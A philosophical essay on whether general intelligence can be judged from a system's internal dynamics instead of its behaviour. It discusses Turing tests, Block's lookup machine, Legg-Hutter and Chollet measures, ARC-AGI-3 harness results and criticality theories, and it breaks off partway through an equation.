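# Can general intelligence be assessed from a system's internal dynamics rather than its outputs?

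## What does it mean to assess intelligence from the inside?

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task, as opposed to skill at one of them. Researchers nearly always assess it from the outside, by giving a person, an animal or a machine questions or tasks and scoring the responses. Some authors think intelligence lies in the process that produces the responses rather than in the responses themselves. A few of them propose to assess it from the inside, by measuring how a system's internal state changes from one step to the next.

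Two programs can add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The other adds the units, carries the one if needed, and then adds the tens. Given 47 and 38, both return 85, and they agree on every other pair too. On the behavioural view, intelligence consists in what a system does or could do, whatever goes on inside it, so the two programs are equally intelligent. The structural view holds that intelligence consists at least partly in a system's internal organisation, so one program could be more intelligent than the other.

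The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, judge intelligence by behaviour alone. If a machine works well in a huge range of situations, they do not care whether it runs a clever algorithm or an enormous table of prepared answers. They also quote an opponent, R. R. Gudwin, who thinks that black-box tests are not enough and wants to examine the architecture and the algorithms.

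The adding programs make Gudwin's case look a little stronger than it is, though, because their outputs can differ. The rule can add 100 and 1, but the table has no entry for that sum. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the two programs never had the same behaviour and that the tester stopped asking too early. The dispute only matters when two systems agree on every question anyone could ask them, which is why the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds whole conversations by looking up stored replies.

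In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue that a definition of intelligence should mention only inputs and outputs, so that nobody can dismiss a machine because humans think differently. Yet they also say that a complete look-up table has perfect skill at its task and may have no intelligence. So they require learning, stored knowledge and reasoning as well. A tester can check for learning from outside by teaching the system something, but reasoning is harder to check. They grade it by how many correct causal relationships a system's internal model of the world contains, and it is not obvious how anyone could count those without looking inside the system.

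### Three separate claims

The proposal to assess intelligence from the inside usually combines three claims. The constitutive claim, which is the structural view itself, is that intelligence consists at least partly in internal organisation. The evidential claim is that internal organisation gives an observer evidence of how intelligent a system is. The measurement claim is that researchers can now extract the relevant property from existing systems and quantify it.

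The constitutive claim could be true while the evidential claim is false. Intelligence might consist in organisation, but people, octopuses and computer programs might be organised so differently that no feature anyone can name tracks intelligence across all of them. An observer would then learn very little from looking inside. The evidential claim could also be true while the measurement claim is false, because the feature that indicates intelligence might be buried in billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

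Someone who holds the behavioural view can also accept the evidential claim, since the inside of a machine is a good guide to what it will do on questions nobody has asked yet. Sritriratanarak and Garcia describe how software engineers already work this way, testing a program as a closed box and, when it fails, opening it and following the intermediate steps to find out where. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, gives the example of a thermostat. A resident does best to think of it as having a certain temperature as its goal, while the technician who has to repair it needs to think about the mechanism. A researcher can measure an internal quantity precisely even if it has nothing to do with intelligence, so a successful measurement supports neither of the other claims until somebody has shown a connection to intelligence.

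### Measures that look at outputs

The oldest alternative to an internal measure is the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast and not part of the criterion, though many people treat it as the pass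 mark.

Language models have since done well at versions of the game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and in 36 per cent when it had only minimal instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of its games, so they were not just guessing.

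The result of a Turing test depends on its set-up. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, dropped the time limit and found that only one participant mistook the model for a person, though that experiment used GPT-4, an older model, so the longer conversations may not explain the whole difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which runs the test in Finnish, argues more generally that outcomes depend on the judges and the community as well as the model. They also depend on what the judges attend to. In Jones and Bergen's games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk and only 12 per cent probed knowledge or reasoning. Such conversations are a reasonable test of whether a system can pass for human, but they seem a rather thin test of general intelligence.

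Legg and Hutter wanted something that owed nothing to human judges. They start from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which the formula represents only as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight given to the reward,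 so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. The weighted sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting reflects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, earns nearly all the reward available in chess but almost none elsewhere, so its score is tiny. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, takes the action with the best record nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

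Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every case. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present the formula as a definition, leaving a practical test for later. The choice of reference computer is a more serious worry. They concede that changing it can change which of two agents scores higher, but expect the effect to be small for capable agents and simple reference computers. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, considers the problem much more serious, citing a result that a suitable choice of reference computer can make any software agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

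Bennett argues that a system's success depends on its software, the hardware that runs it and the surroundings that determine what counts as success, so he thinks it pointless to make claims about success from the software alone. This objection applies to Legg and Hutter, who score a disembodied policy. It would seem to apply equally to an internal measure based only on the program and not on what the program is connected to.

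Υ gives the table and the schoolbook rule the same score. Any two systems with the same π in every possible history score the same, because the formula uses nothing else about them.

Chollet's measure is a different sort of thing, although people often file it with the others. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the puzzle benchmark ARC, set it out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His complaint about skill is that developers can buy it. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, a system can reach any score on a task known in advance, and the score then reflects the developers' effort. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Leaving out the averages and weights, each task contributes

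(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Its difficulty here is roughly the share of the solution that a learner still has to work out when it already has its starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution already present at the start, and experience is the relevant new information the system takes in during practice. Chollet measures all three by program length. For example, if the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the system's initial state needs only 200 more bits to write it, then priors are (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8.

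Chollet's measure accounts for what a system knew beforehand and what it saw in practice, as well as how well it scored. Prior knowledge is part of the system's initial state, so a list of answers can't reveal it. Testers have to inspect the system, or at least know what its builders put in. Chollet wants them to control for built-in knowledge, but he treats the built-in ways of learning as the intelligence itself, which the test is meant to characterise without inspecting them.

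Both adding programs score close to zero on Chollet's formula, because each begins with everything it needs and so faces almost no generalisation difficulty. The formula separates systems that learn from systems that do not, so it does not distinguish the table from the rule. Whether intelligence is efficiency, or efficiency is only one sign of it, is a separate question. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency but accepts that efficiency is a manifestation of it.

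In practice, most developers use benchmark suites rather than these formulas. A benchmark suite is a collection of tasks with a fixed scoring rule; BIG-bench and HELM, for example, cover a range of language tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, the benchmark that grew out of Chollet's puzzles, with their standings on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences. Models that did better on one did not reliably do better on the other. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should drop the idea of intelligence as a hidden trait that explains performance, and instead measure how broadly and reliably a system performs.

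That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two tests can disagree because no common trait exists or because one of them measures it poorly, and popularity with users is a doubtful test of intelligence. A trait can also be real without being universal, as Chollet's comparison with physical fitness illustrates. Scores for sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would all correlate across people, and it makes sense to call someone fit, even though no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. But Dhar and colleagues are right that anyone who posits an inner property should say what it predicts that a broad enough set of scores does not.

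### Neural networks in plain terms

The machines discussed here are mostly artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The basic unit takes numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns any negative number into zero. With inputs of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. Many units side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's final outputs fit the training examples, after which the weights normally stay fixed. The numbers the units compute are called activations, and they change with every input.

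A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through dozens of layers, where the computation at each position can also draw on earlier positions. It then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A long answer requires hundreds of these passes.

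In Jones and Bergen's Turing test study, persona instructions changed GPT-4.5's activations but not its weights, and its win rate doubled. An internal measure based only on weights would give the model the same score with or without those instructions. One based on activations could give two different scores, and it would then be unclear, as it is with the Turing test, which score reflects the model's own intelligence.

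### States, trajectories and the Jacobian

In mathematics, a dynamical system is anything with a state and an update rule that determines the next state. Turing's 1950 paper describes a simple example. A wheel clicks round through three positions, one click a second, unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in only one position. The wheel's position is the state, the clicking is the update rule, and the sequence of positions is the trajectory.

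The lamp is dark in two of the wheel's positions, so a glance at a dark lamp does not reveal which position the wheel is in. Watching for a few seconds does, if the wheel is turning. If someone holds the lever down while the lamp is dark, watching will not show which of the two positions the wheel is in, however long it continues. More generally, a difference in internal state may show up in the output later, only under other inputs, or never.

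Many systems settle into an attractor, a state or set of states that trajectories approach from all around and then do not leave. A pendulum with friction, for example, ends up hanging straight down whichever way someone pushed it. The Jacobian is a matrix, a square grid of numbers, that describes how a small change in each part of the present state alters each part of the next one. For a single number x with the rule "square it", the Jacobian is the slope, 2x. Near x = 0.25 the slope is 0.5, so a small error halves at the next step, while near x = 1 the slope is 2, so the error doubles. Because the same rule can damp disturbances near one state and amplify them near another, the result depends on where one measures.

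With two variables the grid has four entries, and eigenvalues become useful. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some direction in the state space exists along which the matrix does nothing except multiply by λ. Consider a state made of two numbers, x and y, with this rule:

new x = −c × y

new y = c × x

The rule rotates each point a quarter turn around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by c. Its Jacobian is the same everywhere, with top row (0, −c) and bottom row (c, 0).

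When c = 0.5, a state starting at (8, 0) moves to (0, 4), (−2, 0), (0, −1) and then (0.5, 0). It spirals in towards the origin, which is an attractor. When c = 1, the state moves from (8, 0) to (0, 8), (−8, 0), (0, −8) and back to (8, 0), and repeats this cycle forever. The circle it follows is not an attractor, because a state pushed out to distance 9 keeps circling at distance 9 rather than returning to distance 8.

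The eigenvalues give both results without computing each step. An eigenvalue λ must satisfy −c × y = λ × x and c × x = λ × y. The second equation gives y = c × x ÷ λ, and substituting this into the first gives λ² = −c². So λ is plus or minus c times i, the square root of −1. The i indicates rotation. A disturbance dies out if the size of λ, which is c, is below 1, persists if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1.

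When time is continuous instead of divided into steps, the Jacobian gives rates of change, and stability depends on whether the real parts of its eigenvalues are below 0, rather than whether their magnitudes are below 1. If x changes at the rate −a × x − y and y at the rate x − a × y, the eigenvalues are −a plus or minus i, so the real part is −a. When a is above zero, every disturbance shrinks, and a is its relaxation rate, the speed at which it dies away. When a is zero, the state circles forever. At least one proposal treats a pattern in such numbers as the mark of general intelligence.

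Like the adding programs, the two versions of the step-by-step example can produce the same output from different internal dynamics. Suppose each has a display that shows only whether the state lies east, north, west or south of the origin. If both start at (8, 0) and run undisturbed, their displays match forever, at least in exact arithmetic, although the shrinking system has eigenvalues of size 0.5 and the circling system has eigenvalues of size 1. Nobody would call either system intelligent, but they respond differently to a small push. After ten steps both displays show west, but the shrinking state is less than 0.008 from the origin, so a push of 0.01 to the east flips its display. The circling state is still 8 away, so the same push leaves its display unchanged.

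## Why might behaviour fail to settle whether a system is intelligent?

A small push affects the shrinking system and the circling one differently, so a tester who can push them will eventually tell them apart. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a harder case, arguing that two systems could act alike in every situation, including situations that never arise, while one is fully intelligent and the other has no intelligence at all. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason of any kind, rather than the quality that one person has more of than another. He defends psychologism, his name for the claim that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

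### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block first repairs the view he wants to attack, so that it does not fail for a trivial reason. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. Under that definition the test could never be wrong, even if a machine failed by accident or passed by luck. The definition also makes intelligence depend on the judge. A strict judge may mark a machine down merely for its peculiar style, while a gullible one may accept almost anything. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, the chatbot he had written.

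Block therefore removes the judge. He doubts that anyone can define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms, but grants it for the sake of argument. Intelligence then becomes a disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A disposition is what a system will do in response to each input, so one can write it out as a list of inputs and outputs.

This still misclassifies people who are paralysed or pretending to be unintelligent. They can think, but they are not disposed to reply. Block therefore moves from dispositions to capacities. A capacity is what a system could do under suitable internal conditions, so each line of the list now mentions an internal state as well as an input. For example, if someone asks the question, and the listener wants to answer and can move her mouth, a sensible reply follows. Block calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception, on which intelligence,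 or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block designed his machine as a counterexample to the view that anyone who could fake intelligence perfectly through every possible conversation would have to be intelligent. This view survives the usual objections to behaviourism. Many philosophers reject behavioural definitions of pain because a good enough actor can show all the signs of pain without feeling any, but faking intelligence that well seems to require intelligence.

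### The machine that looks everything up

English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a very large team that goes through them all and keeps those in which the second party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. A machine stores the finished list on tape.

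When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, and the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up. In a simpler version, the team writes a single reply to each possible opening remark, then a single reply to each possible follow-up, so that the list becomes a tree and the machine only has to follow its branches.

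This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so the neo-Turing Test conception classes it as intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He concludes that no behavioural capacity is sufficient for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. Block imagines a creature whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. A picture with a thousand dots can take 2^1,000 forms, so there are only finitely many sequences of pictures in an hour. A team could in principle list them all, along with the right movements, and build a robot that acts intelligently everywhere by looking up what to do.

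### Why Block thinks this is not prejudice

Block argues that psychologism can recognise intelligence in minds that work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian and human minds differ as two computer programs might if one drew inferences directly from English sentences and the other first translated them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

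His psychologism holds that some kinds of processing, such as searching a stored list, do not amount to intelligence, but it doesn't require intelligent systems to share any one kind. Similarly, a university can fail students for copying without requiring the others to write in a particular way.

This tolerance leaves Block with little to say about what intelligent processing is. He says his machine lacks "richness", which perhaps has something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would count paper clips as alive, which doesn't require a theory of life. That seems fair as an argument against the behavioural view, but a researcher can't measure richness without knowing what it is.

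### Does the machine really lack intelligence, and why?

A defender of the behavioural view can accept the example and call the machine intelligent. Legg and Hutter, who judge intelligence by behaviour alone, are close to this position. Block replies that people already treat some performances as misleading. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White on one board and Black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. He looks like a genius until someone notices the copying.

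Jones, the chess player, merely echoes other people's intelligence, and the table might seem unintelligent for the same reason. But Block says in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident, with no team behind it, would be just as unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the debate should be about a table of roughly this sort. The table must cover every input without relying on vaguely imagined tricks, and it must not have been made by sentient beings acting out the replies. No team can then be credited with the pun, so the case against the table's intelligence rests entirely on how simple its search is. It still seems right to call the table unintelligent, but the verdict is less comfortable because the comparison with Jones no longer supports it much.

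Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but for a different reason. He thinks its linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, however it processes information, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

This works only if the machine sometimes behaves differently from an intelligent person, and Block has replies to the obvious cases. An interrogator might ask about this week's news, which the team could not have known. But the team could have the machine answer as an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. An interrogator might also teach the machine an invented word and ask it to use the word in a sentence, but the tree already includes that conversation.

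The best candidate for a behavioural difference between a person and Block's lookup table is that the table runs out of stored replies after an hour. Block points out that people have limits too, since no human could sit a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. His opponent can answer that a person would carry on if death, boredom and limited memory did not get in the way, whereas the table would stop regardless. Block agrees, but this answer relies on a theory about what goes on inside a person, because it separates their language mechanisms from the memory and motives that limit them.

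Ben-Yami's reply therefore looks weak against the machine as Block describes it, but it is much stronger against any table somebody could build, because a real table would run out of entries very quickly.

### How big would the table be?

Block's rough estimate assumes 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it has only one reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply, but that still makes 10^750 branches.

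A far shorter chat is already out of reach. Suppose the interrogator types five questions of ten words each. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, takes English to carry about five bits of information per word. Each extra word then multiplies the number of likely texts by 2^5, or 32:

likely first questions: 32^10 ≈ 10^15

likely sets of five questions: 32^50 ≈ 2 × 10^75

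The table needs a reply for every set. If each reply also has ten words, or 50 bits, the replies to the fifth question alone take up about 9 × 10^76 bits. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, they would fill a cube about 4,700 light years on each side. This leaves out all the unlikely things an interrogator might type.

The calculation also works in reverse, from the size of the store to the longest conversation it can support:

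longest conversation = log₂(bits in the store) ÷ bits of conversation per second

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, first allows the universe 10^200 bits, far more than physicists think it can hold. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, enough for 670 characters or 140 words of conversation. Shieber also calculates how long a store of memorized replies could keep up a conversation at 200 words a minute. A store as big as the universe would last about 37 seconds, or 27 if signals have to travel through it before the machine can answer. One with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds. Making the universe ten times wider adds only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second of conversation requires a store about 100,000 times bigger.

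But any single conversation would fit on a small tape, so the judge also needs a reason to think the machine could have handled all the others. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts hit red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Similarly, if a machine gives sensible replies in at least 75 per cent of k randomly chosen conversations, the probability that it could manage fewer than half of all possible conversations is below e^(−k/16). This is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand.

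Shieber agrees with Block that a machine that has memorised all the answers is conceivable, and that passing a Turing test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that no physical object could pass enough of these tests by memorisation. Block had anticipated a similar objection, and replied that the behavioural view is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

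Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's machine supports the constitutive claim that intelligence depends partly on internal organisation, while Shieber's calculation concerns evidence and implies that a tester can rule out one kind of internal organisation without opening the machine. Block discusses a similar proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would count a capacity as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block says that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because it is a condition on the processing.

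The size argument rules out complete memorisation but not a mixture of memory and simple tricks. Block suggests a hybrid, with a modest number of stored trees and some of ELIZA's tricks, that would do only as well as real people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. Shieber's argument requires questions to be spread across the whole range of possible topics, but human judges don't choose them that way. Small talk was common in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, so a machine could have done well by handling only a narrow range of conversation.

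### The behavioural case for language models

Language models are not complete look-up tables, because no computer could store one, but it is still disputed whether their behaviour is good enough evidence of general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say that it is, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for their university, explains that they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, which no human has, or require a system to work the way a brain does.

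They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers ordinary conversation of the kind in a Turing test. The middle tier covers gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judge that leading models meet the lower two tiers, and that most humans are credited with general intelligence on weaker evidence than that.

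Chen and colleagues argue mainly that people should infer understanding in machines as they do in each other, from conversation and problem-solving. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes them as saying that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding".

In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that people never inferred one another's intelligence from behaviour alone. They also know that other people have brains like theirs, grew up as they did and are not secretly using a phone. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a town where many people make convincing fake fruit. This seems right, and it weakens the demand for equal treatment, because identical behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. It doesn't show that language models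 lack intelligence. Maudlin also says language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Two of the commentary's replies to objections also have problems. Critics say that language models have no internal model of the world, and Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's table can do that equally well, so by this standard it has a world model too. Critics also object that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. Their skill is equal, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent.

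Others object to how the commentary frames the issue. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers built these systems to produce the signs of thought, so using those signs to evaluate them is circular. This is a good reason to be suspicious of fluent conversation, but a weaker reason to doubt a solution to a new mathematical problem, where an answer that merely looks right will fail.

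### Capacity and exposure

Another objection is that we can't tell from a test score where the answers came from. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that every benchmark score depends on both capacity and exposure. By capacity they mean the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which differs slightly from Block's use of the word. Exposure is whether the system met the relevant material in training. An adult might fail an exam because she has never come across the subject, or pass because she has already seen the questions, and either result tells us little about her intelligence.

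A simple formula brings out the problem. Suppose a system has seen a share e of the questions before and gets all of those right, and that it solves a share c of the rest. Then

score = e + (1 − e) × c

A system could score 80 per cent on a test by solving 80 per cent of the questions without having seen any of them before. It could get the same score if it had seen 60 per cent of the questions and solved half of the rest, or if it had seen 80 per cent and solved none of the rest. The last case is a small version of Block's table.

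Subasioglu and Subasioglu are too pessimistic in thinking that, because training data are neither public nor fixed, nobody can correct afterwards for a system's exposure to test questions. Testers can write new questions once training has finished, which removes exposure to the exact questions, though not to similar ones. Developers can also search their own training data. Looking inside the system doesn't easily avoid the problem, because exposure shaped the weights as much as the answers.

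They also cite Chen and colleagues' admission that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. They argue that without one, the field has no principled basis for deciding what to work on next, and they propose five architectural conditions to guide it. The lack of such an account is a good reason to study mechanisms but a weak reason to deny that the models are intelligent, since people recognised intelligence in one another long before anyone knew what neurons did.

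One of their examples is out of date. They say that systems which had mastered the first ARC benchmark score in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, a successor designed to resist memorisation. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, and 99.9 per cent with different supporting software. ARC-AGI-3 is a separate test, but these scores undermine the suggestion that leading models score poorly whenever a test is hard to memorise.

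### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. A language model can play only through a harness, software that shows it the game, sends back its moves and determines what it keeps from one request to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort:

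| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large at maximum effort and larger at every other setting. Even with effort set to none, the Provider Adapter beats the best Standard result by 34 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness.

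That article's headline overstates the harness's role, since a harness cannot play a game by itself. But the choice of harness affects other models' results too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

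Block distinguishes between a system's dispositions and its capacities. Astra's score of 62.7 per cent reflects how it behaves under one set of conditions. The score doesn't show that it lacked the capacity to do better, because the same model scored higher under different conditions. A defender of the behavioural view could therefore treat the higher score as the model's true capacity. This is reasonable, especially as human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

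Testers have to judge which equipment merely lets a system use its abilities and which does part of the task for it, because the scores alone don't show this. ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run its own code, and the model built itself maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize counts that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

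Anyone using an internal measure would face the same decision, as they would with GPT-4.5's persona instructions. The Provider Adapter preserves hidden reasoning that is part of the state determining Astra's next move, so a measure of how that state changes could also give two results.

### Which part of the processing matters?

Block's table differs from a human speaker in many ways. It holds every answer in advance, never works anything out, and needs an enormous amount of storage. Its dynamics are also odd, since its state is little more than its place in the tree, and each remark moves it one branch further along, with no way back. A theorist could pick any of these differences as the reason it lacks intelligence. Because the example changes them all together, it supports an explanation based on dynamics no more than one based on learning or compact storage.

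Block describes another machine that separates some of them. It contains a theory of how neurons work and the current state of every neuron in a particular person's brain, and it calculates how those states change. It needs no giant table, and it can keep going for years. Its simulated neurons follow the same trajectory as the real ones, so any measure computed from that trajectory would give the machine and the person the same score. In 1981 Block thought that this machine was arguably unintelligent as well. If so, reproducing a human brain's dynamics in a simulation is not enough for intelligence. Shieber reports that Block later felt he had gone too far. But even if the simulation is intelligent, it reproduces the brain's causal organisation along with its trajectory, so we can't tell from it which of the two is responsible for the intelligence.

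## Can intelligence be defined by how a system's states evolve?

If intelligence is defined by a system's trajectory, the path its states follow over time, then Block's neuron-by-neuron simulation counts as intelligent because its states follow the same path as the brain's. Some people will happily accept that, but since a pendulum also has a trajectory, they still have to say which trajectories amount to intelligence.

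### Intelligence at the edge of instability

One long-standing candidate is criticality, the condition of a system at the border between disturbances dying out and growing. Suppose each active neuron activates m others on average. If m is 0.5, one spike leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 spikes in all, and the signal dies out almost at once. If m is 0.99, the total is 100, and if m is above 1, the activity can grow without limit. A network with m close to 1 can therefore carry a small signal a long way without it overwhelming all other activity.

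In this simple model, bursts of activity at m = 1 follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2, so bursts of about 1,000 spikes are roughly 32 times rarer than bursts of about 100. Recordings from the cortex show much the same pattern. *Critical Scaling and Metabolic Regulation in a Ginzburg-Landau Theory of Cognitive Dynamics* (Kim, 2026) builds a theory of biological intelligence around this idea. In this theory, the brain continually uses energy to keep adult cognition near a critical state, and dementia sets in when it can no longer do so. One of the theory's testable predictions is that extra neural noise, as in dreaming or under psychedelic drugs, should lengthen the distance over which brain activity is correlated.

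Kim also derives an exponent of 3/2 for how sharply the brain's sensitivity rises as its "structural stiffness" K falls, and presents this as consistent with the recorded bursts. This doesn't seem to work, because Kim's formula for the sensitivity has one term proportional to K^(−3/2) and another proportional to K^(−2). The second dominates as K approaches zero, so the exponent should be 2. In the branching model, the average burst grows as 1/(1 − m), an exponent of 1.

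Even if brains are critical, so are many things that nobody considers intelligent. A magnet heated to the right temperature is critical, and a pile of sand is the textbook example of a system that brings itself to a critical state. So criticality could be part of a definition of intelligence, but not all of it.

Monaco, Rajan and Hwang (2021), in *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence for AI and computational neuroscience*, give dynamics a more modest role. They argue that it would be impractical for the brain to rewire itself every time it revises a concept, so something faster must read and update its long-term memory, and they look for it in oscillations, synchrony and sequences of neural activity. They use these dynamics to explain intelligence, but they hold that intelligence is for adaptive behaviour and would judge it by how well an organism controls its environment to survive.

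### Chae's criterion

In *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026), the physicist Byung Gyu Chae defines superintelligence by how a system's internal dynamics are organised, not by its speed, size or performance on tasks. The definition concerns intelligence of a kind beyond the human, not general intelligence. Chae reasons that humans are more than faster apes because language and social organisation came with a reorganisation of cognition, and he expects superintelligence to require another one.

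He begins with an equation of motion. The system's state, x, is a list of N numbers, and it changes at the rate

ẋ = −G⁻¹(x) ∇Φ(x) + R(x)

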